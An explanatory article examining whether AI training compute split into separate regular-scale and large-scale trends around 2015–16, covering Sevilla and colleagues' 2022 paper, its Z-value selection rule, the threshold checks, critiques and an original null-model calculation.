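# The large-scale era hypothesis: did AI training runs split into two trends around 2015–16?

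## What did the 2022 paper claim?

The large-scale era hypothesis holds that a separate class of very large AI projects appeared around the end of 2015, when large companies began to train systems with ten to a thousand times as much computation as other well-known systems of the day. It also holds that the computation used in this class has grown at its own pace since. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) proposed the hypothesis in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, after collecting figures for 123 systems from seven decades. They dated the start to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and counted GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, among the later members.

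### Training compute and its growth

A modern AI model contains a large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training means running examples through the model and adjusting the parameters to improve its output, and each pass takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications. Training compute is the total number of these operations in the run that produced the finished model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. (FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.) Because the totals run to twenty digits or more, researchers write them in the form 4e21, meaning 4 followed by 21 zeros, and compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A model trained with 4e21 FLOP took a thousand times as many operations as one trained with 4e18, a difference of three orders of magnitude.

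Developers often don't report how much compute they used in training, so others have to estimate it. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's documentation for the database that grew out of the 2022 paper, describes two main methods. The first is to count the operations. For the usual kind of language model, the total is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training examples times the number of passes over the data, because each example takes two operations per parameter to produce an output and four more to work out the adjustments. The second method starts from the hardware. OpenAI reported that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days of work on a V100 chip. That chip can do at most 125 trillion operations a second, and real training runs reach perhaps 30% of the maximum. Over 2,500 days of 86,400 seconds each, that comes to 8.1e21 FLOP.

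The paper's compute figures cover only the final training run. Teams usually train a model several times to choose its settings, and those trial runs can use a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a plain-language summary of the paper, explains that the trial runs were left out because researchers seldom report them. The figures therefore understate a project's total compute by an amount that outsiders can't work out.

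Researchers usually express growth in compute as a doubling time. If compute doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year. A doubling time of 10 months means growth of 2^1.2, or about 2.3x a year, and one of 6 months means 2^2, or 4x. Over five years, a 10-month doubling time gives six doublings, a factor of 64, while a 6-month doubling time gives ten, a factor of about 1,000. Anyone forecasting the big models of 2027 from the data of early 2022 had to decide which rate applied to them, and the large-scale hypothesis is in part an answer to that question.

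To get a doubling time out of scattered data, Sevilla and colleagues used log-linear fits. They took the logarithm of each model's training compute, plotted it against the publication date and fitted a straight line:

log₁₀(compute) = a + b × (date in years)

The slope b is the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year. A doubling is 0.301 of an order of magnitude, so the doubling time in months is 12 × 0.301 / b. A straight line on such a plot means a constant percentage growth rate. The fit produces a slope for any set of points, whether or not they belong together, so somebody has to decide on the grouping beforehand. This limitation comes up repeatedly with this hypothesis.

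### The 123 milestone models

Nobody has a complete list of the machine learning systems ever trained, so Sevilla and colleagues studied only what they call milestone models. These had to have a learning component, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. They also had to meet at least one test of notability: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important improvement on the previous best result, or deployment in a notable setting. Papers from 2020 onwards had not had time to gather citations, so the team used its own judgement for those. The candidates came from literature reviews, earlier datasets, the most cited papers at top conferences, the website Papers With Code and individual suggestions.

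This was a large dataset for its time. OpenAI's 2018 analysis had used 15 systems. But the sample consists of famous systems, and the authors warn that it leans towards large models, recent models and work published in academic papers. Even a "regular-scale" model in this dataset is therefore a well-known one, which thousands of researchers may have cited but which didn't use an extreme amount of compute. Student projects and companies' routine product models would mostly have used less compute and been left out of the data.

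The team also removed five of the 123 systems because their compute was more than two standard deviations below that of other systems from about the same time. Many of these came from fields that were new to machine learning, such as poker and the card game Hanabi. The team kept the high outliers because it most wanted to study the systems that used the most compute.

The database has changed a good deal since the 2022 paper. In *Inclusion*, Epoch AI counted 3,545 models in June 2026. A model can now qualify as notable if, among other criteria, it has 5,000 citations or cost more than a million dollars to train. Cost was not a criterion in 2022. The meaning of "large-scale" has also changed. In the 2022 paper, a model is large-scale if it used far more compute than its contemporaries. In *AI Models*, Epoch AI's page for the database, the term now means any model above 1e23 FLOP. AlphaGo would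 fall below that threshold if its training compute were 4e21 FLOP, where the 2022 large-scale trend begins.

### Three trends, two of them at once

The paper's main results are three fitted lines.

| Trend | Period | Models | Fitted line, start to end (FLOP) | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deep-learning | 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 3e4 to 2e14 | 21.3 months (17.0 to 29.3) | 1.5x |
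| Regular-scale | 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 7e14 to 2e22 | 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0) | 4.3x |
| Large-scale | September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 4e21 to 8e23 | 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1) | 2.3x |

One cell in this table differs from the original. Sevilla and colleagues end the regular-scale line at 2e18 FLOP in their summary of results, which looks like a misprint. A line that starts at 7e14 and doubles every 5.7 months for twelve years ends at about 3e22, and they give 2e22 in their more detailed tables.

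The pre-deep-learning trend roughly follows Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a given area of chip doubles about every two years. For half a century, researchers increased the compute they used about as fast as chips improved. Growth became almost four times as fast around 2010, when deep learning took hold. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers, often on graphics chips. Few people dispute this change in growth, and OpenAI had already found a similar one, though it dated the change to about 2012.

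In the 2022 paper, the large-scale trend starts in 2015 and runs alongside the regular-scale trend, which continues up to 2022 at lower levels of training compute. The paper's era names (Pre Deep Learning Era, Deep Learning Era and Large-Scale Era) suggest that each era ends when the next begins, but this is true only of the change around 2010.

The authors count the steadiness of the regular-scale trend as evidence for their view. The trend they fit to 20 models from 2010 to 2016 has a doubling time of 5.3 months, and the one they fit to 60 regular-scale models from 2016 to 2022 has a doubling time of 5.9 months. The earlier line also ends at about 3e18 FLOP, where the later one starts. If the large-scale models are included, the later line starts at about 1e19 FLOP, three times higher, and its doubling time is 6.7 months. Removing the large-scale models therefore makes the two lines join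 more closely. It is unclear how strongly this supports the authors' view, because systems in any one year differ by several orders of magnitude, and a threefold step is small by comparison.

The slower growth of the large-scale models is less certain than the two precise doubling times suggest. To get the intervals in the table, the team refitted each line 1,000 times on resampled data, each time multiplying every compute estimate by a random factor between a half and two. The intervals for the two trends overlap, so a doubling time of about eight months fits either. Sevilla and colleagues say that the apparent slowdown might be noise, and at one point they describe the large-scale models as growing "at a similar rate" to the others. The number of models in the group also varies, from 16 in the summary table to 19 or 20 in others, with doubling times of 10.7 and 10.3 months. The paper's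 "10 months" is a fair rounding of all of these doubling times.

### How large was the gap?

The paper gives three different figures for the distance between the two trends. The abstract describes models with 10 to 100 times the compute, which is one to two orders of magnitude. In the body, the new trend exceeds the old one by two orders of magnitude, and in the conclusion it started two to three orders of magnitude above it. Two later summaries also give two to three orders of magnitude. One is the team's own on the Epoch AI website, and the other is co-author Heim's (2023) *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, a short article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

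The fitted lines explain most of this spread, because the upper line rises more slowly and the gap narrows over time. At the start of 2016, the detailed fits put the regular-scale line at 3e18 FLOP and the large-scale line at 4e21, a ratio of about 1,300, or just over three orders of magnitude. By early 2022 the lines are at 2e22 and 6e23, a ratio of 30, or one and a half orders. The conclusion describes the start of the trend, so its figure fits 2016, though it is a little low, while the abstract's 10 to 100 fits the later years. Neither figure describes the gap over the whole period.

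At the paper's rates, the gap between the two trends closes by more than a quarter of an order of magnitude a year, so they would meet in 2027 or 2028. After that, the "large-scale" models would be smaller than the regular ones, which is impossible if large-scale models are by definition the ones that stand out above the rest. At least one of the two rates therefore had to change, or the split had to disappear.

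If you sort any collection of models by compute, then fit one line to the top fifth and another to the rest, the upper line will lie well above the lower one because of the sorting. A gap between two fitted lines is therefore evidence for two kinds of project only if few models lie in between, or if something other than compute also distinguishes the two groups.

### What the authors were unsure of

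Sevilla and colleagues write that they made an "intuitive decision" about which systems belonged to the new trend and justified it afterwards with a statistical cut-off based on the Z-value, which measures how far a model's compute lies above that of its contemporaries. They say that the data could be interpreted in other ways. They argue that the three eras help to explain the jumps in the data, but say in the conclusion that they are "not confident" in the distinction between large-scale and regular-scale models.

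In its summary for general readers, Epoch AI lists the three eras among the paper's "more speculative" contributions and asks how one can be sure that the large-scale trend isn't noise. It answers that the trend changes little under different cut-offs, though the exact threshold remains debatable and only more data could settle the matter.

The authors were also unsure of the cause. They suspected that companies had become willing to spend much more on certain flagship projects, perhaps for publicity like that from a victory at Go, perhaps in the hope of a product to sell. But they conceded that without inside knowledge it was hard to tell whether AlphaGo and its successors were a new category of project or the continuation of a trend. They still preferred the two-trend account because they thought it was a better guide to what happened after 2017, and because they thought a sharp departure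 in funding explained the large models.

The paper proposed the hypothesis tentatively, but the hypothesis did not always appear with that caution. A reader who sees "the Large-Scale Era" as a heading, with a start date and a doubling time to one decimal place, could easily take it for a settled finding.

### Three ways to read the same points

The data leave at least three accounts standing, and they differ in what else ought to be true.

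"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" describes the large-scale models as a separate trend with its own cause. Some companies decided in 2015 or 2016 to pay for much larger training runs, while everyone else went on as before. If so, few systems should fall between the two groups. Those companies' budgets should show a break at about that time, and the break should not depend on one or two unusual systems. The regular-scale trend should continue unchanged. Extending the large-scale trend from 8e23 FLOP in early 2022, with its doubling time of 9.9 months, gives a forecast of about 2e25 FLOP in early 2026, with the regular-scale trend still below it but catching up.

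A sceptic can say that the large-scale models are simply the upper tail of one spread, since compute varies widely among notable systems in every year and some always lie far above the average. On this view, many models should fall between the two groups, and the same cut-off applied to the years before 2015 should also pick out a "large-scale" group, which company budgets couldn't explain. Sample size may also contribute, because the paper's fits use 20 models for 2010 to 2016 and 79 for 2016 to 2022, and a larger sample will tend to contain more extreme cases even if the underlying spread hasn't changed. A slower large-scale trend would count against the simplest version of this view, because if the spread stays the same width, its top should rise as fast as its middle. However, the intervals overlap, so it remains unclear whether the large-scale trend really was slower.

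The remaining possibility is a single trend that jumped and then slowed. The 2022 paper discusses a version of this, in which compute doubled every four months or so until the end of 2017 and every five months after that. The slowdown looks sharper among the largest systems alone. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the training compute of the largest models doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the three years before. On this reading, AlphaGo and its successors were the last part of a period of fast growth, and the whole frontier slowed once the easy gains had run out. The growth of the largest models should then bend visibly around 2017 or 2018, even if the models aren't first divided into two classes. A single line with a bend should fit them better than a straight one, and after 2022 one growth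 rate should describe the frontier, with no second population of models.

The slowdown reading needs an explanation for the climb, and OpenAI had offered one in 2018. Its *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* fitted a single trend with a doubling time of 3.4 months, but also drew a dividing line at 2016. OpenAI attributed the change mainly to engineering. Larger batches of training data, automated searches over model designs, specialised chips and faster connections between those chips had all raised the number of chips that could usefully work on one model. On this account, the limit that was lifted in 2016 was technical, though the extra chips also had to be paid for.

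For that reason, proof that companies spent far more on training in 2016 than in 2014 would not settle whether there was a separate regime or a single trend with a jump in it, since we would expect the extra spending in either case. The two accounts differ on whether the other notable systems, which lacked such budgets, continued on a trend of their own or were the lower part of the same movement. The upper-tail reading is easier to test against the 2022 data because it depends largely on the systems in the middle, and so on the rule that assigned each of them to one group or the other.

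## How were the large-scale models picked out?

Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale systems by eye from the plot, then looked for a numerical rule that would select the same ones. They settled on counting a system as large-scale if its training compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems from about the same time. They then fitted one line to the large-scale systems and another to the rest.

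Starting by eye is acceptable, since people usually notice patterns in plots before they can define them. But the team chose the threshold of 0.76 to summarise a judgement they had already made. It lets other people repeat the sorting, but it adds no support for a real boundary at that value. If the team had fixed the threshold in advance, for a reason unconnected with these data, a clean separation there would have been a successful prediction.

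### The Z-value

The rule uses each system's Z-value:

Z = (log₁₀ C − m) / s

Here C is the system's training compute, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of log₁₀ compute among systems released around the same time.

In an invented example, a new system has five neighbours that used 1e17, 1e18, 1e19, 1e20 and 1e21 FLOP. Their logarithms are 17, 18, 19, 20 and 21, so m is 19 and s is 1.41. If the new system used 3e20 FLOP, its logarithm is 20.48 and its Z-value is 1.48 / 1.41, or 1.05, which makes it large-scale. A system with 1e20 FLOP has a Z-value of 0.71 and falls just short of the threshold. If the 3e20 system had appeared three years later, among neighbours that each used a hundred times as much compute as these five, its Z-value would have been −0.37 and it would not have counted as large-scale.

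In the real data, the Z-value threshold of 0.76 meant roughly 14 times the typical compute of the time. This estimate comes from fitting a single line to all 79 systems of 2016 to 2022. The line rises by 3.7 orders of magnitude and accounts for a third of the variation in log compute. If the systems were spread evenly over those years, the standard deviation around the line is about 1.5 orders of magnitude. The threshold is fairly low, since more than a fifth of any bell-shaped distribution would exceed it.

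The threshold for counting as large-scale was also lower for the newest systems. The neighbours of a 2018 system include later ones, most of which used more compute. The data stop in early 2022, so a system from January 2022 has only older neighbours. Typical compute was growing by about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, so with a window of two years on each side, the missing later half lowers the neighbours' mean by roughly 0.6 orders of magnitude. A system near the end of the data could therefore be labelled large-scale and then lose the label once later papers were added.

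The team also took the starting date of the large-scale era from the plot. They applied the upper cut only to the years in which they had already seen a new trend, so the rule can't show when the era began.

### Loose ends

Anyone who tries to repeat the sorting will find several discrepancies. According to the methods text, the team removed low outliers by comparing each system with others from within 1.5 years, and used "a similar methodology" for the high ones, but the table of definitions gives two years. The text applies the upper threshold "after 2016", but the large-scale group includes AlphaGo, from 2015. In a forum reply soon after publication, Sevilla gave the threshold as 0.72 instead of 0.76.

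The size of the group is also inconsistent. It is 16, 19 or 20 depending on the table. One table has 19 systems for the whole period, but when it splits the period at December 2017, it has 7 before that date and 15 after, for a total of 22. The counts probably differ partly because the dataset changed between drafts. The figure that highlights the outliers showed 19 large-scale systems in the paper's first version and 20 in the revised one.

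These choices have little effect on the growth rate. Widening the window from 1.5 to 2 years adds systems whose typical compute differs by at most another 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is small compared with a standard deviation of 1.5. They matter more for the many systems near the threshold.

### What the confidence intervals cover

The paper's intervals come from a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result depends on which cases happened to be in the sample. A computer draws 20 systems at random from a group of 20, putting each one back before the next draw. Some systems come up two or three times, and on average about seven don't come up at all. The computer then fits a line to the drawn systems and records the doubling time. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the doubling times forms the interval.

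The team multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between a half and two to allow for errors. They drew the factor evenly on a logarithmic scale, so an increase was as likely as a decrease of the same proportion. They chose this range because their two estimation methods had differed by about a factor of two on the few papers where they tried both.

For the group of 20, the median doubling time is 10.4 months, with an interval from 7.6 to 21.9. The interval is lopsided because the doubling time is inversely proportional to the slope. A slope of 0.35 orders of magnitude a year means a doubling time of 10.3 months. Raising the slope by 0.15 shortens the doubling time by about three months, while lowering it by 0.15 adds almost eight.

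The paper's description of the bootstrap does not include re-sorting the systems after changing the compute figures. Yet doubling a system's compute figure raises it by about 0.2 standard deviations, by the rough figure above, which is enough to lift its Z-value from 0.6 to 0.8 and move it from one group to the other. The intervals therefore express uncertainty about the slope of a given group, but not about which systems belong in it.

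### The objection, and the systems near the line

Soon after the paper came out, the machine learning researcher Stella Biderman, posting as StellaAthena, challenged the selection on an online forum. It seemed to her that the authors had taken a handful of each year's most expensive models and given them a different label. She asked why Turing NLG, GPT-J, GShard and Switch, all large language or translation models of 2020 and 2021, fell outside the large-scale era, and whether it was only because they weren't the very largest of their year. She also pointed out that the dataset left out a lot of research, including work aimed at smaller models, and suspected that a slightly different sample of papers could lead to wildly different conclusions.

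Sevilla replied that suspicion of the distinction was reasonable. He still defended it, mainly because he thought companies had abruptly raised their budgets for some flagship models around 2016, but he described the selection of large-scale models as half intuition and half convenience. He also conceded that the team should have been more open about the effect of choosing another threshold.

He then named 13 systems that one could reasonably put on either side, and the revised paper repeats the list:

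- Language and translation models: Megatron-LM, T5-3B, Turing NLG, GShard (dense), Switch, PanGu-α and HyperCLOVA
- Game-playing systems: Libratus (poker) and OpenAI Five (the video game Dota 2)
- Image models: iGPT-XL and DALL-E
- Others: ProtT5-XXL, which models protein sequences, and NASv3, which searches for neural network designs

Three of Biderman's four examples are on this list. Thirteen doubtful cases is a large number relative to the large-scale group, which has only about 20 members.

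### The threshold check

In the March 2022 revision, Sevilla and colleagues also tested two lower thresholds. For each, they re-sorted the 83 systems from 2016 to 2022 and refitted both trend lines.

| Threshold | Large-scale systems | Large-scale line, start to end (FLOP) | Large-scale doubling time (95% interval) | Regular-scale line, start to end (FLOP) | Regular-scale doubling time (95% interval) |
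|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 3e21 to 6e23 | 10.3 months (7.6 to 21.9) | 3e18 to 1e22 | 6.0 months (4.6 to 8.5) |
| 0.6 | 26 | 3e21 to 4e23 | 10.7 months (7.8 to 19.5) | 3e18 to 9e21 | 6.0 months (4.6 to 8.6) |
| 0.54 | 32 | 2e21 to 3e23 | 11.6 months (8.3 to 22.1) | 3e18 to 5e21 | 6.7 months (4.9 to 9.9) |

The authors conclude that the differences are small, which is true of the growth rates. The large-scale doubling time changes by little more than a month when the group grows by 60%. This rules out one suspicion, that the team chose the 0.76 threshold because it happened to give a slow trend.

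The agreement is weaker evidence than three separate tests would be, because all three large-scale groups include the same 20 systems. The team also only lowered the threshold. A higher threshold, such as 1.0, would have left fewer systems and a noisier line, but it would have shown whether the most extreme systems follow the same trend as those just above the original threshold.

The check doesn't settle whether there are two groups at all. The upper line ends 60 times higher than the lower one with the threshold at either 0.76 or 0.54, because both lines drop by half at the lower setting. Lowering the threshold moves a dozen mid-sized systems into the upper group, which reduces that group's average and takes the largest systems out of the lower group. If the systems were spread continuously, the gap between the lines could stay the same in this way too.

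The counts in the table are more informative than the slopes. Twelve of the 83 systems have Z-values between 0.54 and 0.76, and six of those are between 0.54 and 0.6. A small shift in the threshold therefore changes the membership a great deal, whereas it should hardly matter if the large-scale models were a separate population with few systems near the boundary. Errors in the compute estimates could hide a narrow gap, and 12 systems are a small sample, but the crowding fits Biderman's suspicion better than the authors' account.

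Trying more thresholds doesn't test whether two overlapping populations describe the Z-values better than one does. A proper test would compare the two fits, with a penalty for the extra complexity of the second population.

### How the sample affects the labels

Sevilla answered Biderman's point about the choice of papers by saying that nobody could cover every milestone model, and that the team had tried changing which papers they excluded without much effect on their conclusions. In the paper's appendix on limitations, the team considers what would happen with a sample of 1,000. Most of the additions would be less-cited papers with smaller compute budgets. If these were spread evenly over time, the team argues, the trend lines would shift downwards and keep their slopes. But obscure papers from recent years are easier to find than old ones, so the sample would gain small systems mainly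 at the recent end. The team expected this to shorten the average doubling time in recent eras, since the smaller systems had apparently been growing faster.

The labels are more fragile than the slopes, because each system's Z-value depends on its neighbours. In the invented example, the system with 1e20 FLOP had a Z-value of 0.71 and counted as regular. If somebody found two more papers, each describing a small neighbour with 1e16 FLOP, the mean would fall to 18.1 and the standard deviation would rise to 1.81. The same system would then have a Z-value of 1.03 and count as large-scale.

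Missing large systems could matter just as much. The sample leans towards academic papers, so it may lack some large commercial systems, and nobody outside the companies knows whether these would have filled the gap between the two groups or widened it. The team chose the milestone papers from 2020 onwards by judgement, so the large-scale trend in that period depends on subjective choices about both which systems to include and which to call large.

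Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) faced the same difficulty in choosing leading models for *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, and compared four methods. Most gave similar growth in training costs, but selecting the 20% of models furthest above the overall compute trend gave a flatter slope. They explain that this rule imposes an "artificially flat floor" and leaves out many early models. They also object that any rule based on distance from a trend depends on which models outside the frontier are in the data. They preferred to take the ten models with the most training compute at any given time, which requires the dataset to be complete only at the top.

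### What replaced the rule

Ben Cottier still selected large-scale systems by eye for Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023). He kept the 2022 group and added five newer systems that looked large on the plot: Chinchilla, PaLM, OPT-175B, Parti and Minerva. The training cost of the large-scale systems grew much more slowly than that of all systems together. Cottier thought this was mainly because the selection gave extra weight to high outliers. Some of the earliest, such as AlphaGo Zero, were so extreme that later ones looked modest by comparison. He continued to believe that spending on the largest systems had grown more slowly, but he became less certain about how it would change in future.

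By May 2024 the original paper's team had replaced the Z-value rule with the running top ten. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* acknowledges that the team had chosen 0.76 to match their intuition about which models counted as leading ones. It reports that the new definition is less sensitive to outliers and to low-compute models.

They also applied both rules to the same enlarged dataset, covering 2010 to May 2024. Under the old rule, the training compute of the selected models grew 3.7x a year, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 4.0. Under the new rule, it grew 5.3x a year, with an interval of 4.9 to 5.7. Over five years, those rates compound to factors of about 700 and about 4,200.

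Each rule appears stable when its cutoff is varied. Lowering the 2022 threshold barely changed the slope, and Epoch AI found growth of between 5.15x and 5.44x a year whether it counted the top five models, the top twenty or any number in between. But switching from one rule to the other changes the growth rate by more than one would expect from either check. The top-ten rule also does not test whether large models form a class of their own, since any dataset with at least ten models has a top ten.

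## Would one continuous spread of models give the same picture?

Sorting models into two groups is enough to create a gap between their fitted lines, so the reported gap supports a second class of projects only if it is larger than sorting alone would produce. We can check this by assuming that companies' habits didn't change in 2015 and that the well-known systems of the next six years formed a single population, and then calculating how large a gap the 0.76 threshold would create.

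Nobody seems to have published that calculation, so the one here is original. It uses only figures from the 2022 paper. It assumes that the logarithm of compute follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around one rising straight line, that the width of the scatter stays the same from 2016 to 2022, and that publication dates are spread evenly over those years. All of these assumptions are doubtful to some degree. Statisticians would call this the null model because it has no split in the trend.

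### A single spread, cut in two

In a normal distribution, 22.4% of cases lie more than 0.76 standard deviations above the mean. That would be about 19 of the 83 systems that Sevilla and colleagues used in their threshold check. The actual count was 20, or 24%.

The distance between the two groups follows from the height of the normal curve at the cut, which is 0.299:

mean of the upper group = 0.299 / 0.224 = 1.34 standard deviations above the line

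mean of the lower group = 0.299 / 0.776 = 0.385 standard deviations below the line

The group means are therefore 1.72 standard deviations apart. The cut runs parallel to the trend, so lines fitted to the two groups would be the same distance apart in every year.

To express that distance in orders of magnitude, we need the scatter, s. The paper doesn't state it, but it does give R², the share of the variation in log compute that a line accounts for. For the single line through all 79 models of 2016 to 2022, R² is 0.33. Dates spread evenly over six years have a variance of 6²/12, or 3, so a line with slope b accounts for a variance of 3b², and the rest is scatter:

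s² = 3b² × (1 − 0.33) / 0.33

The published slope of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year gives a scatter of 1.23, but that slope is rounded. The same line's 6.7-month doubling time implies a slope of 0.54 and a scatter of 1.33. The line's end points, which are rounded more coarsely, imply a slope of 0.62 and a scatter of about 1.5, the figure used earlier to express the threshold as a multiple of typical compute. The expected gap is 1.72 times the scatter, which is 2.1 to 2.3 orders of magnitude for the first two estimates and 2.6 for the third. The paper's two lines are 3.1 orders of magnitude apart at the start of 2016 and 1.5 apart in early 2022, an average of 2.3.

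Sorting alone would thus produce a gap of about the size that the paper reports. This doesn't show that there was only one population, because the estimate of the scatter comes from the same data. If there were two populations, the distance between them has already widened that estimate. The size of the gap is also weak evidence for either account, although the reported average is closer to what a continuous spread would give. If compute were spread evenly between a floor and a ceiling, the gap would be 1.73 standard deviations, almost the same as for a bell curve. Even two tight clumps with nothing between them would give only 2.4 standard deviations, or about 3.2 orders of magnitude.

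The two separate lines also fit their own groups better than the single line fits all the models. R² rises from 0.33 to 0.48 for the regular-scale models and to 0.66 for the large-scale ones. Splitting a single population would also raise R², because each part of a divided bell curve is narrower than the whole. The lower part keeps 56% of the variance around the line and the upper part 23%, which would raise R² to 0.47 and 0.68. The close match for the large-scale models is partly coincidence, since their actual trend line has a shallower slope than the one in the null model.

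| Quantity, 2016 to 2022 | One normal spread, cut at 0.76 | Published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Share of models in the upper group | 22% | 24% |
| Average gap between the lines (orders of magnitude) | 2.1 to 2.3 | 2.3 |
| R² of the lower line | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| R² of the upper line | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Models with Z-values between 0.54 and 0.76 | 6 of 83 | 12 of 83 |
| Narrowing of the gap over the period (orders of magnitude) | about 0.2 | 1.6 |

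The calculation simplifies the paper's rule by comparing each system with a fitted line instead of with its neighbours within two years. Under the paper's rule, growth inside that window makes the neighbours look more scattered, which raises the threshold, but systems from the last two years have mostly older neighbours, which lowers it. The two effects nearly cancel, so the expected share stays at about 22%.

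### The slope that stayed the same

A single population would also show the steady regular-scale slope that Sevilla and colleagues took as support for their view, with doubling times of 5.3 months before 2016 and 5.9 months afterwards. Removing every model more than a fixed distance above a trend line lowers the line but doesn't change its slope. In the real data, too, the slope hardly depends on whether the large-scale models are removed. When they are included, the doubling time after 2016 is 6.7 months (interval 4.9 to 10.0), and the interval for the earlier period is 3.9 to 8.5 months.

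The level of the regular-scale line is more informative than its slope. The 5.3-month figure comes from all 20 models of 2010 to 2016, while the regular-scale line is fitted only to the lower part of the later population. If the population had not changed, cutting off the top should have lowered the later line by 0.385 standard deviations, or about half an order of magnitude. The regular-scale line would then start at about a third of the level where the earlier line ends. It actually starts at the same level, 3e18 FLOP, and the line through all the later models starts three times higher.

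The width of the scatter gives some support to the same conclusion. The formula above gives 1.1 orders of magnitude for all models before 2016, 1.3 for all models afterwards and 1.1 for the regular-scale models alone. The regular-scale models after 2016 therefore resemble all the earlier models in slope, level and spread, as we would expect if the large-scale models were an addition to the existing population.

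This is the best support the published fits give for two trends, but it depends on only 20 early models. With so few, the earlier line's final level is uncertain by about half an order of magnitude either way, which is as large as the step. The estimate of the earlier scatter could easily be off by 0.2, which would account for most of the difference in width.

### The models in the middle

A normal distribution has 7.1% of its cases between Z-values of 0.54 and 0.76, which is about six of 83 systems. The actual number in that band is 12, about twice what we would expect from one continuous spread.

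By chance, 12 or more cases would fall in the band in only about one sample in 70, but that figure overstates how unusual the surplus is. The team also chose the lower threshold of 0.54 after seeing the data, as an example of another reasonable cutoff, and a threshold chosen that way is likely to take in a cluster of doubtful cases.

The crowding is stronger evidence against an empty space between the groups than against the existence of two groups. This example assumes that regular-scale models scatter by 1.1 orders of magnitude and large-scale ones by 0.5, that the centres are 2.3 orders of magnitude apart, and that 24% of models belong to the upper group. The two groups would then overlap enough to put about four of 83 systems in the band, while a single population would put about six there. Neither figure is close to 12, and the difference between them is too small to detect in a sample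 of this size.

Later data give a fuller view of the middle. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed the compute thresholds that governments write into AI rules. To check their method, they counted the notable models of 2020 to 2023 by distance from the largest model. Subtracting their cumulative counts from one another gives the number in each half order of magnitude:

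| Distance below the largest model (orders of magnitude) | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 4 | 15 | 11 | 6 |
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

Any gap between the two populations should appear near the midpoint of the 2022 paper's two lines, which was about 1e23 FLOP in early 2022. That is roughly an order of magnitude below the largest models of 2021, which used a little over 1e24. In 2021 and 2022, the bands on either side of that midpoint both contain more models than the top band does, so the counts show no sign of an empty region. They come from a larger database than the 2022 paper's, with somewhat different entry rules.

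Kumar and Manning also plotted, for each year from 2017 to 2023, the share of all training compute that went to models below a given size. On logarithmic axes, the points fell close to a straight line across the whole range of sizes, with a slope between 0.9 and 1.1. A slope of 1 means that models ten times larger receive ten times as much compute in total, so there are about equally many models in each order of magnitude. Two well-separated populations would produce a flat stretch in the line, because there would be no models of intermediate size to raise the share. However, a straight line on such a plot can hide a modest dip in the number of models at some sizes. Kumar and Manning also removed the AlphaGo family as outliers, which makes the early years a weaker test of the 2022 claim.

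### The narrowing gap

One unchanging spread does not explain why the two lines get closer. It would have kept the gap at a little over two orders of magnitude, but the gap falls from 3.1 to 1.5.

The sorting rule itself produces a little of this narrowing. The threshold for counting as large-scale is lower for the newest systems and higher for systems from 2016, which have mostly later neighbours because the sample contains so few systems from before that year. Both effects make the early members of the upper group more extreme than the late ones. By a rough calculation, they would narrow the gap by 0.2 orders of magnitude over the period, an eighth of the observed change.

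The two slopes' confidence intervals overlap, but that can happen even when a difference is larger than chance would usually produce. Looking at the difference directly is a better way to judge whether the rest of it is noise. The slopes are 0.61 and 0.34 orders of magnitude a year, and the published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.12 for the difference of 0.27. Chance would produce a difference as large as the one that remains after subtracting the part due to the sorting rule about one time in twenty.

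The narrowing gap is weak evidence against a spread of constant width, because people noticed the pattern before anyone thought of testing it. Nor is it specific evidence for a second class of projects, since the gap would also narrow if the top of a single population had slowed down, or if a few extreme systems happened to fall at the beginning of a line fitted to only 19 points.

### Why the rule cannot date an era

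Under the Z-value rule, some systems will count as large-scale in any period with a reasonable spread. If the Z-values of the 20 models from 2010 to 2016 were normally distributed, four or five would be above 0.76, but the team did not apply that upper cutoff to those years.

When Epoch AI applied the old rule to all years from 2010 to May 2024, the training compute of the selected models grew 3.7x a year. For all notable models, it grew 4.1x a year, with a 90% interval from 3.7 to 4.6. The doubling times are 6.4 and 5.9 months, much closer than the 9.9 and 5.7 months in the 2022 summary.

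One spread of constant width would produce similar growth rates, but the comparison isn't decisive. The 2022 line for large-scale models began in late 2015, whereas the new one also covers earlier years. If the largest models had jumped in 2015 and then grown slowly, a single line through the whole period would be steeper because it included the jump. The recalculation does show that models qualify as "large-scale" under the rule as readily in 2012 as in 2020, so the fact that some qualify after 2015 is no evidence that an era began then.

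The growing sample would also have made an upper group seem to emerge around 2016. The 2022 dataset has about three models a year from 2010 to 2016 and 13 a year afterwards. The highest of three random draws from a normal distribution is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 13 is 1.67 above. Better coverage alone would have raised each year's largest model by about one order of magnitude relative to the trend, although the records of late 2015 rose by more than that.

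### How to tell one population from two

A proper test would measure each model's distance above or below the trend, because growth over time would otherwise blur any clusters together. It would then check whether the distribution of those distances has one peak or two, without sorting the models into groups first.

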